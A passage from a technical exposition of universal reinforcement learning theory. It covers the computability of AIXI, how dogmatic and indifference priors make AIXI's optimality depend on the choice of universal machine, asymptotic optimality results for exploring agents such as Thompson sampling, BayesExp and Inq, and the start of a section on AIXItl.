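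This is compatible with the density theorem, under which a computable table of first moves can be ε-optimal from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, anything after step 44 changes the value at the start by less than 0.01. In Leike and Hutter's mixture, the table has to contain the right answers for the few dozen programs that the agent may be asked about by then. If the zero first appears at step 1,000, the table has no answer for that program. A wrong choice there barely reduces the value at the start, but it reduces the value at that step by at least 0.2.

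### Computability with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter study the same questions for agents that maximise the utility of a whole history. They assume that the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and they treat missing probability pessimistically, as the worst possible continuation. If the environment is lower semicomputable, so is the highest achievable value at the start. For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, this value equals the ordinary recursive value.

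A program can therefore find better and better lower bounds on the highest Legg–Hutter score. It has no corresponding upper bounds, so it has no general way to certify that a policy is within 0.01 of the maximum.

The result can fail if missing probability means death and some rewards are negative. If every reward is −1, for example, the expected total falls whenever the program raises its estimate of the probability that the environment continues. A program can approach the value from above if all rewards are negative, but it may be unable to approach it from either side if their signs vary. The value remains limit computable if a program can compute the discount tails, because it can then estimate expected gains and losses separately up to some planning depth and bound the rest.

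Wyeth and Hutter say that their result does not directly improve the limit-computable approximation to AIXI, because the proof of that approximation needs only limit-computable values. Lower semicomputability is also usually lost once the agent has a history, because the value is then divided by that history's probability. An agent comparing two actions can skip the division, since both values have the same denominator. But it still has to compare two rising estimates, and which one is larger can change any number of times. Lower semicomputability is stronger than limit computability, but it is useful mainly for versions of AIXI that act on proven lower bounds.

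### Whether an ideal must be limit computable

In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter say that a model of a perfect agent that is not limit computable would be "useless to guide practical research". The argument is that no program would then approach the model's behaviour, however fast the computer and however long it ran. If a policy requires two nested limits, every computable schedule for increasing j and k together fails after some histories, because a schedule that always worked would make the policy limit computable.

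But the line could also be drawn lower, at programs that halt with the answer. The user of a limit-computable policy needs a large enough k and cannot find out how large. The user of a Δ⁰₃ policy needs a large enough j, and then a k large enough for that j. In both cases the output at any given moment may be wrong and the user cannot tell, so neither policy gives a guarantee to someone who has to act by a deadline. In practice, the step from knowing the error to not knowing it may matter more than the step from one unknown number to two.

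Strictly applied, the criterion rejects AIXI in the universal mixture built from P₀ and P₁, because no best policy there is limit computable. Yet limit-computable policies come within any chosen margin of AIXI's value at every history, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI has inspired practical applications. It would fit this case better to require only that some limit-computable policy come close to the ideal policy in *value*, even if no program converges to the ideal policy's actions.

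An ideal can also be useful before anyone knows whether a program can approach it. Researchers introduced reflective oracles to describe agents that reason about equally powerful agents. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Leike later constructed a limit-computable one. If researchers had required limit computability from the start, they would have had to set the idea aside until then.

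## How the prior determines which policy is best

AIXI is best only relative to the weights in its mixture. In the earlier example with two environments, the best first move was left when the weights were 0.7 and 0.3. If we divide the first weight by four, to 0.175, the best first move becomes right.

The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) can change by this much because K depends on the choice of universal machine. A program for one machine runs on another if we put a translation program, or *compiler*, of some fixed length in front of it. If the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long, the complexities differ by at most c and the weights by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, which is four when c is 2.

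Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much two universal machines can differ in the probability they give the same string. In its example, a simple machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second machine prints this string if its input is 0, and runs the first machine on the rest of the input if it begins with 1. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above ½.

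### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Suppose a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior to guess the next bit of a computable sequence, always choosing the more probable bit. Each time it guesses wrong, the prior has given the true bit a conditional probability of at most ½, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. But that probability never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The predictor therefore makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is.

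Changing the machine raises this limit by at most the length of a compiler. For a machine altered in Müller's way, the compiler is one bit long, so the limit rises from K to K + 1. The altered machine gives half of its probability to one arbitrary string, but a predictor that uses this machine rules out that string as soon as the sequence differs from it.

According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of universal machine matters only for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation, but predictions on different machines converge as the sequence grows. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a bound on the code length of n data points from a statistical model. The bound contains the loss of the best-fitting parameters, terms that grow roughly as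 the logarithm of n, and a constant. Changing the universal machine affects only the constant.

A predictor can correct a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this difference to build a prior that can make AIXI behave in almost any way. They take a universal mixture ξ, a computable policy π and a small number ε, and define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent acts as π would. From the first deviation onwards, ν gives only reward 0. Since a program can compute π, it can detect a deviation, so ν is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class.

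The next step is to mix the two. With the weights from Leike's thesis, which are slightly simpler than those in the 2015 paper, the result is

ξ′ = (1 − ε) · ν + ε · ξ

This is again a universal mixture, because ξ gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

Let h be a history that π can produce. Following π from there is worth V(π, ξ, h), because ν and ξ agree as long as the agent follows π. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε. Therefore, whenever

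V(π, ξ, h) > ε

the action of π is the only best action in ξ′. Leike and Hutter call these weights a *dogmatic prior*.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and π is the policy of doing nothing, which has a value of 0.3 in ξ. Another action might have a value of 0.9 in ξ but only 0.009 in ξ′, so an AIXI with this prior does nothing.

Experience does not change its mind. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after h is

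(1 − ε) · ν(h)/ξ′(h) = 1 − ε

which is the weight it had at the start. The odds are still 99 to 1 after a million steps. A single deviation could settle the matter, because any reward above 0 would show that the environment is not ν. But the agent expects this test to cost it almost everything, so it never makes it. Meanwhile its estimate of what π earns becomes accurate, by on-policy value convergence.

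A dogmatic prior stops keeping the agent on π when π does very badly, because the agent then has little to lose by deviating. Dogmatic priors are therefore consistent with the proof that no program computes AIXI. In the diagonal environment for π, AIXI still deviates eventually, but it may take much longer. In the earlier example with weight 1/1,000, a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 raises the limit from about a million steps to about 160 million.

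Leike and Hutter apply the construction to a task where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns about ⅓, so a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Similarly, an agent that chooses repeatedly among several slot machines can get stuck on any machine that sometimes pays.

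AIXI does succeed at the prediction task if it maximizes only the next reward. Once it has learned that π is about to guess wrong, it expects almost no reward from following π at that step, so it has no reason to keep following π.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that one can get a dogmatic prior without unusual weights, by choosing a universal machine whose ordinary Solomonoff prior is dogmatic. For ε = 1/128, the machine could read seven bits before the program. If all seven are 0, it runs the program normally. Otherwise it runs the program normally until the agent deviates from π, and gives reward 0 from then on.

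Other Bayesian agents face the same problem if their class contains environments with irreversible mistakes and we can choose the prior weights freely. Leike names an exception, when the class contains only Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to every state, and the agent's horizon grows without limit. The agent then has time to explore everything again, whatever its prior. Even in such a class, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent if its horizon stays bounded.

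### The indifference prior

A second construction by Leike and Hutter makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Their altered machine takes the first m bits of its program as a mask. It runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine, but swaps the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1.

Every mask has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the ordinary machine are equally likely to form any sequence of m zeros and ones. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the percepts it expects, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction is less robust than the dogmatic prior because the machine depends on m, and if an agent lives longer than m steps, its choices matter again after step m.

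### Scores under a different prior

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can imitate any computable policy π almost perfectly. If the discount factor is 0.9, acting as π does for 44 steps is enough to bring AIXI's initial value within 0.01 of π's in every environment, by the truncation lemma. Only finitely many histories are possible in those 44 steps, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them. If ε is smaller than all these values, AIXI follows π throughout the 44 steps.

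Leike and Hutter conclude from the density theorem that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score under ξ. They also conclude that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for such a policy scores almost as low under ξ, although it has the highest possible score under its own mixture ξ′.

Conversely, every computable policy π, even one that does nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the highest score under some universal mixture. That highest score may be low. It is close to what π earns in ξ, because the prior makes the alternatives look worthless without making π any better. For agents with a fixed lifetime, the result is exact, since for every policy there is a mixture in which its actions are the only best ones.

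We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to evaluate it. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one a particular AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. If the new prior gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while a policy that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

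### Why Pareto optimality does not help

AIXI is *Pareto optimal* for every universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. The prior gives every environment positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest.

Leike and Hutter show, however, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that a policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose differently at some step k, after a history h that both can produce. Consider an environment that replays the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action at step k and reward 0 forever if it does not. In this environment, the value of π exceeds that of σ by Γₖ/Γ₁, which contradicts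 the assumption about σ.

The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program needs only one finite history and one action to simulate the environment. The environment also has finitely many states, so the property is just as trivial in much smaller classes. The property doesn't even exclude a policy that always does nothing, because some environment punishes any movement forever.

*Balanced* Pareto optimality, a stricter property that Hutter proved for AIXI, compares policies by their weighted average performance over all environments. It is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the prior.

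### What closeness to AIXI is worth

A program that comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score is as good a substitute as the prior allows. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, a program that does nothing can score that close to AIXI. More computing power does not help, because a better approximation of AIXI follows the same dogma more closely.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says Solomonoff's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory derives it from first principles. Those principles favour short programs, but they do not determine the machine on which to measure length, so a dogmatic machine satisfies them too. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI "nearly parameter-free". This accurately describes its definition, but the one large remaining parameter, the choice of machine, can make AIXI imitate any computable policy. Leike concludes that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence,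 and that this seriously challenges Hutter's 2005 expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

These theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that a machine chosen in good faith would be bad. Leike and Hutter suggest that their examples could guide the search for a *natural* machine by showing what to avoid.

### Short compilers

One proposal is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from an agreed reference machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their two constructions in terms of K(U), the length of the shortest program for U on itself.

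| Prior | Bits needed to run U on the altered machine | Bits needed to run the altered machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic, policy π | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

A limit of 100 bits in the first column would exclude this indifference prior for lifetimes above 100 steps. It would hardly affect dogmatic priors, since ε = 0.01 takes seven bits and ε = 10⁻⁶ takes twenty. A single bit gives ε = ½, which is enough to keep AIXI on a policy worth 0.6 when another would earn 1. In prediction, by contrast, one bit adds at most one error.

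The second column excludes dogmas about complicated policies, but not about policies with very short descriptions, such as "always take the first action". Leike and Hutter also object that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. If U is dogmatic, the test favours machines that share U's dogma.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. His second machine, with the million-bit string, can imitate the first after reading one extra bit, whereas the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second. He therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

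To turn this into a measure, he defined a random walk among universal machines. Feeding a machine one bit produces a new machine that takes the rest of the input. The walk chooses each bit at random, but only moves to universal machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be that machine's natural weight.

Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. He constructed a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits, behaves like an ordinary universal machine if all of them are 0, and otherwise becomes Mᵢ₊₁. A walk that starts at M₁ continues along the series forever with probability

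½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.289

so it may never return. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable patterns, for example those in which a certain string of bits resets every machine to the same one. But no such set is uniquely natural, because relabelling the outputs of all its machines by any computable one-to-one rule produces another set with a stable pattern, in which the relabelled strings have the old probabilities. Müller interprets this as renaming the things that the strings describe. For instance, there are many ways to assign strings to the possible states of a gas, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over another.

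He argues that this ambiguity will defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. His theorems cover only his own approach, but the argument applies to any method that treats all labellings alike. It doesn't apply to a method that prefers some labellings, but that preference is another choice that someone has to justify. Treating all labels alike can also harm an agent. The indifference prior treats the names of the actions alike at each step, so the agent's choice of action makes no difference.

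### Background knowledge and exploration

For prediction, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting existing knowledge before the data. If the combined sequence is long enough, the choice of machine has little effect on later predictions. An agent could likewise start with a long record of earlier interaction. If every action in the record is the one π would take, the record gives no evidence against a dogmatic prior, but a record of successful deviations refutes it. Even then, some other machine gives high weight to an environment that tolerates deviations until the record ends and punishes them afterwards. Background knowledge therefore helps only if we choose the machine without such exceptions in mind.

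Another remedy keeps the prior but makes the agent explore more than is optimal under it. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards while it still knows little beyond its prior. Meulemans and colleagues mention *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ξ part of a dogmatic mixture, so the agent eventually tries something other than π. It then finds out if the punishment was imaginary, but if the environment really is ν, it earns nothing from then on.

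## Whether a computable agent can learn to act near-optimally

A dogmatic prior can make a bad policy score well because AIXI's score is an average over environments, weighted by that prior. A stricter standard requires that, in each environment of some class, the agent's value converge to that of the best policy for that environment. This standard does not weight environments, so changing the prior cannot make a bad policy meet it.

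### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let hₜ be the history after a policy π has acted in an environment μ for t steps. The policy's loss at that point is

Lₜ = V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)

where V*(μ, hₜ) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of the standard. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class if Lₜ converges to 0 in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average loss (L₁ + … + Lₜ)/t converges to 0. If chance plays a part, the convergence must have probability 1.

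*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a policy that is not strongly optimal but whose average loss converges to 0. One action always gives reward 1, the other always gives 0, and neither has any lasting effect. The policy takes the worse action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it is not strongly optimal. Its average loss still converges to 0 because these steps become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million.

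Neither version limits how long the agent may take to learn.

### Exploration without end

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Leike points out that the proof covers only deterministic policies.

Suppose the action "up" always gives reward ½ and "down" always gives 0. The value of a strongly optimal policy must converge to ½ in this environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing down three times in a row loses more than a quarter of the remaining value, so after some step T the policy never does this again. A second environment is identical except that after step T, three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below ½, although always playing down has a value of at least 0.9³, or about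 0.73.

A weakly optimal policy can keep checking for such changes if it does so more and more rarely. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step k it also starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of about log k random actions. New bursts keep starting forever, but with natural logarithms they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

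The agent's hypothesis changes only finitely often, because an environment that fails to fit the history never fits again and the true environment always fits. Suppose the final hypothesis led to a lasting average loss. Then, for some fixed number h, bursts would start infinitely often at moments when some sequence of h actions would produce a percept that contradicts the hypothesis. With two actions to choose from, a long enough burst contains that sequence with probability at least 2⁻ʰ. One of the bursts would eventually produce the contradicting percept, so the hypothesis could not have been final.

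If the agent looks too far ahead, even weak optimality can be impossible for a deterministic policy. With discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), the tail Γₜ is 1/t, so at step t half of the remaining weight is on step 2t and later. Suppose playing up gives ½ and playing down gives ¼, but the agent may be able to unlock a reward of 1, only by playing down from some step t until step 2t. If the reward exists, always playing down is worth about ⅝. But by the time a search ends, it has taken up half of the agent's steps so far, and a failed search leaves an average loss of at least 1/64. The agent therefore fails if it searches infinitely often in an environment with no hidden reward, or if it stops searching in an environment that has one.

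### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. Action 0 always gives reward ½. Action 1 either gives reward 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior gives "forever" a weight of ½ and each i = 0, 1, 2, … a weight of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)). With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at step 0 is worthwhile, because its expected value is 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it.

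If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0, the weight of "forever" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the certain ½. The agent never tries action 1 again. If the action starts to give reward 1 at step 1,000, the agent loses ½ at every step from then on.

Orseau's theorem covers every prior that gives all deterministic computable environments positive weight. In Leike's version of the proof, one action gives reward ½ and the other starts a detour without reward. A detour that starts at step t is long enough to use up all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight. If AIXI took infinitely many detours, its value at the start of each would be at most 1/t, and by on-policy value convergence its own estimate would also approach 0. But the true environment μ keeps a weight of at least w(μ) and offers ½, so the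 estimate never falls below w(μ)/2. AIXI must therefore eventually stop taking detours. Some other environment is identical up to that point and then gives reward 1 for the action AIXI no longer takes.

### No program is asymptotically optimal

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. For any program p, there is an environment that gives reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from p's, and 0 otherwise. The best achievable value in this environment is always 1, but p's value is always 0. An agent following p could start earning rewards at any step by deviating from it, so p's failure is not due to irreversible mistakes.

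They leave open whether a program with a source of random numbers could do better, though they think it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules out this possibility. Suppose there are two actions and a program can compute the probability with which the agent takes each. The environment estimates both probabilities to within 0.005 and gives reward 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The agent takes that action with probability at most 0.505, so its value never exceeds 0.505, while the best achievable value is 1.

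In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) makes a similar argument about prediction. A predictor *learns* a sequence of bits if it makes only finitely many errors on it. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor does not learn it. The shortest program for this sequence is longer than the predictor by at most a constant c.

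Legg then asks what it takes to learn every sequence that some program of at most n bits can produce. Let H be the number of such programs that write forever. A predictor with H built in can run all the programs in parallel until H of them have each written one more bit than the predictor has seen. It then predicts the next bit of the first of these programs whose output matches the data. Once the sequence is long enough, only the programs that write forever write that many bits, and the predictor settles on a correct one. Writing down H takes about n bits, so the whole predictor needs roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits.

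For some constant c, every predictor of m bits fails on some sequence with a program of at most m + c bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of at most n bits must therefore have at least about n − c bits itself. Some complicated sequences are still easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever. Legg also shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose k-th bit takes fewer than 2ᵏ steps to compute, once k is large. The sequences that require a long predictor therefore take extremely long to compute.

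Even when a powerful predictor exists, it may be impossible to prove that it works. Suppose a program searches the proofs in a consistent formal system until it finds a theorem stating that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, then prints that predictor. The program is only about log₂ n bits long, plus a constant. For large n, this is far less than the n − c bits that any such predictor must have, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit for reasonable formal systems is around n = 1,000.

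If an agent receives reward 1 for each correct guess, the bound on length applies to agents too. A program that is weakly optimal in all environments of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this may matter little in practice, because an environment that defeats a program must be about as complex as the program and oppose it specifically. They make an exception for environments that are learning agents, where both sides could need to become ever more complex.

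### Randomised exploration

Random actions are not enough to make an agent optimal. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often. But if an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of times it explores at those steps is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it may never notice the opportunity.

In *Thompson sampling*, the agent randomly draws one of the environments it still considers possible and acts as if that environment were the true one. Leike and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent keeps each draw for a whole *effective horizon*. At step t, this is the number of steps that cover all but a share εₜ of the remaining discount weight, where εₜ shrinks to 0. They prove that if the prior gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, the agent's expected loss converges to 0 in each of them. This property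 is called asymptotic optimality *in mean*, and it holds however fast the horizon grows.

The reason is simplest when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and rules that environment out. If an environment predicts too little, the agent rules it out after drawing a better one and earning more than the first allowed. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time. When outcomes are random, a disappointing reward may be due to chance, so the general proof relies on a measure of how far the predictions of different environments diverge.

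Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent follows each plan for a whole horizon. Suppose one action gives a reward of ½ and the other starts a two-step detour. The detour gives nothing in the true environment, but as far as the agent knows, it may lead to a reward of 1 after some unknown time step. The agent takes the detour infinitely often. After the first step of the detour, turning back would be best in the true environment, but the agent continues with its plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, although the probability of this happening at a given time step converges to 0. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, while Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal without qualification.

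Thompson sampling can also explore much more than is worthwhile under the prior. Suppose an agent has 1,001 slot machines and will play 1,000 times. The first machine always gives 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. If each of the other machines is equally likely to be the good one, the Bayesian choice is to stay with the first machine, which loses a total of 10 compared with always playing the good one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the good one, and loses about 500.

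Lattimore and Hutter's agent *BayesExp* explores for a whole horizon whenever its expected *information gain* exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Information gain is the amount by which a set of observations changes the weights of the environments. For example, if two environments each have weight ½ and a test will decide between them, the expected gain is one bit. Otherwise, when the expected gain is below the threshold, BayesExp follows the policy that is best in its mixture. If the prior has finite entropy, the total expected gain is finite too, so exploration becomes rare. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon grows more slowly than t.

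Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that strong optimality is also possible. Their agent, *Inq*, considers the most informative plan of each length. It takes the next action of an m-step plan with a probability proportional to the plan's expected information gain, but never above 1/(m²(m+1)), which is 1/36 for a three-step plan. At each later step it decides again, at random, whether to continue, so it has some chance of completing every informative plan without ever being committed to a long one. The probability of exploring shrinks as the expected gains shrink, and the loss converges to 0 with probability 1. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting.

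### Which of these policies a program can follow

None of these policies is computable for the class of all computable environments. Every randomising program has an expected loss of at least 0.495 in the environment that rewards the action it is less likely to take, so no such program can be optimal in mean or in the weak or strong sense.

Leike shows that BayesExp lies at the level Δ⁰₃ and expects that it is not limit computable. He obtains a limit-computable policy by replacing BayesExp's two optimal policies, one for reward and one for information, with approximations whose errors shrink over time. This policy is still weakly optimal in all computable environments, provided the horizon grows slowly enough. The diagonal argument does not apply to it, because a computable environment designed against this policy would have to compute its final action at every step, which no program can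 do.

| Policy | Kind of optimality | Conditions | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's explorer | Weak | Deterministic computable environments, geometric discounting | Not computable |
| BayesExp | Weak | Computable environments, horizon grows more slowly than t | Δ⁰₃ |
| Leike's approximation to BayesExp | Weak | Computable environments, slightly stricter limit on the horizon | Limit computable |
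| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | Not computable for all computable environments |
| Inq | Strong | Computable environments, bounded horizon | Not computable |

A program with a source of random numbers can carry out the first policy if every environment in the class is computable and another program can list them. No program can list all computable environments without including some candidates that may end. But Lattimore and Hutter name a smaller class that a program can list, the Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

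### Smaller classes and recoverable mistakes

The usual restriction in reinforcement learning is to *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent in a finite process of this kind can revisit each state as often as it needs to, so simple methods such as occasional random actions are enough for asymptotic optimality. Programs can even come with a guaranteed rate of learning. Leike cites an algorithm by Auer and colleagues whose total loss of reward after t steps grows roughly as

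d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. Four times as many steps only double this bound.

Another approach is to restrict the environments to a finite list. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that an agent can succeed in any finite or compact class by acting on optimistic assumptions. In a finite deterministic class, the agent can pick the environment with the highest achievable value among those that fit its history, and follow the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it. Each contradiction removes an environment from the list, so only finitely many can occur. After the last one, the agent achieves the value predicted by its chosen environment, which is at least the highest value achievable in the true environment.

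An agent's *regret* after m steps is the highest expected sum of undiscounted rewards that any policy could have earned, minus the expected sum that the agent's own policy earns. Regret is *sublinear* if regret divided by m converges to 0. An agent cannot guarantee sublinear regret in general environments, because a wrong first action can make it miss a reward of 1 at every later step.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows any policy, however bad, and switches to the best policy at step t has nearly the same expected value from then on as an agent that followed the best policy from the start, with the difference converging to 0 as t grows. They prove that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment. It follows that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every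 recoverable environment of its class, though the theorem gives no rate.

The theorem also requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and a horizon that grows more slowly than t. If some steps had weight zero, losing reward there would not lower the agent's discounted return. Exploration could take up a constant share of the agent's time if the horizon grew in proportion to t.

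Geometric discounting meets these conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. If returning from a bad state takes one step without reward, the agent loses the same share of its value however late that step comes. This share shrinks over time only if the horizon grows. One suitable choice is γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t. With this discount, 99 percent of the remaining weight falls within about 940 steps at step 10,000 and within about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000. The horizon keeps growing, but it falls from 9 percent of the agent's age to less than 1 percent.

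Without recoverability, even the policy that is best under discounting can have linear regret. Suppose the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 followed by 0.8 forever, or to a reward of 0 followed by 0.9 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a normalized value of 0.82 and the second 0.81. The best policy under discounting therefore takes the first option, and then earns 0.1 less at every later step than it would have with the second.

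### Traps

Asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid *traps*, which are parts of the environment that it cannot leave and where rewards stay low. The loss Lₜ compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap where every action gives 0, no policy can do better, so the agent's loss is 0. Lattimore and Hutter consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

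The standard can even force the agent into traps. Cohen and colleagues show this under the assumption that the true environment does not allow the agent's value to approach 1, the maximum. If a kind of situation that a program can recognise keeps arising, a strongly optimal agent must try every plan that a program can carry out in it infinitely often. If the agent stopped trying a plan after the tenth attempt, it would not be strongly optimal in a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt and then gives reward 1 forever, because it would miss that reward.

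If the plan has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 10,000 independent attempts with probability at most about 0.00005. This probability approaches 0 as the number of attempts grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop arising, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. They reason that an advanced real-world agent with no way left to destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities too. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a similar result about opportunities that arise at a steady rate. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption about the maximum value.

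The proof shows that any event either happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it, so it needs no formal definition of destruction. But it assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including those in which a disastrous action unexpectedly leads to permanent bliss. An agent that can exclude such environments in advance does not have to test them. AIXI does not exclude them, but it can give them too little weight to justify the risk. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, although stopping prevents it from being asymptotically optimal.

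They propose a more modest standard, in which the agent only has to do at least as well as a mentor in the long run. Their agent, *Mentee*, does not explore by itself. It defers to the mentor when it expects to learn enough from doing so, and otherwise follows the policy that is best under its current beliefs. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's policy, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor converges to 0. In a simple experimental environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

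The mentor has to explore safely, but it does not have to be near-optimal. The mentee may never discover a valuable plan if the mentor never tries it. For fully observable processes with finitely many states, Cohen and colleagues cite a stronger result by Kosoy, whose agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, this agent's total regret stays finite. That method does not work in general environments, where the agent may never encounter the same situation twice.

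## Agents built under limits of time and memory

The learning agents described so far have no limit on how long they can compute each action. The computation for a limit-computable policy might run for centuries before its output stops changing, and a real agent has to act sooner. To design an agent that can, one can either look for the best program among those that meet the time limit, or replace the computationally demanding parts of AIXI with simpler ones and see how much of its performance remains.

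### AIXItl

An obvious first step is to keep only environments whose programs have at most l bits and run in at most t steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* works out the cost. With A actions, E percepts and a planning depth of h, each decision takes on the order of

Aʰ · Eʰ · 2ˡ · t

steps. That is about 2ˡ times as long as exact planning in a single environment of this kind. But exact planning makes poor use of time. A chess program that searches every line of play to a fixed depth is a weak player for the time it takes, and an agent that only matches such programs has little practical value.

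Hutter, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, therefore limits the policies and leaves the universal mixture unchanged. His agent, *AIXItl*, chooses among programs that read the history and output both an action and a number, here called the program's *claim*. The claim estimates the expected future reward, under the universal mixture, if the program controls the agent from then on. A program is a *valid approximation* if its claim is at most the true value for every history.

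AIXItl needs three limits: l on the length of a program, t on its running time per interaction step, and P on the length of a proof.

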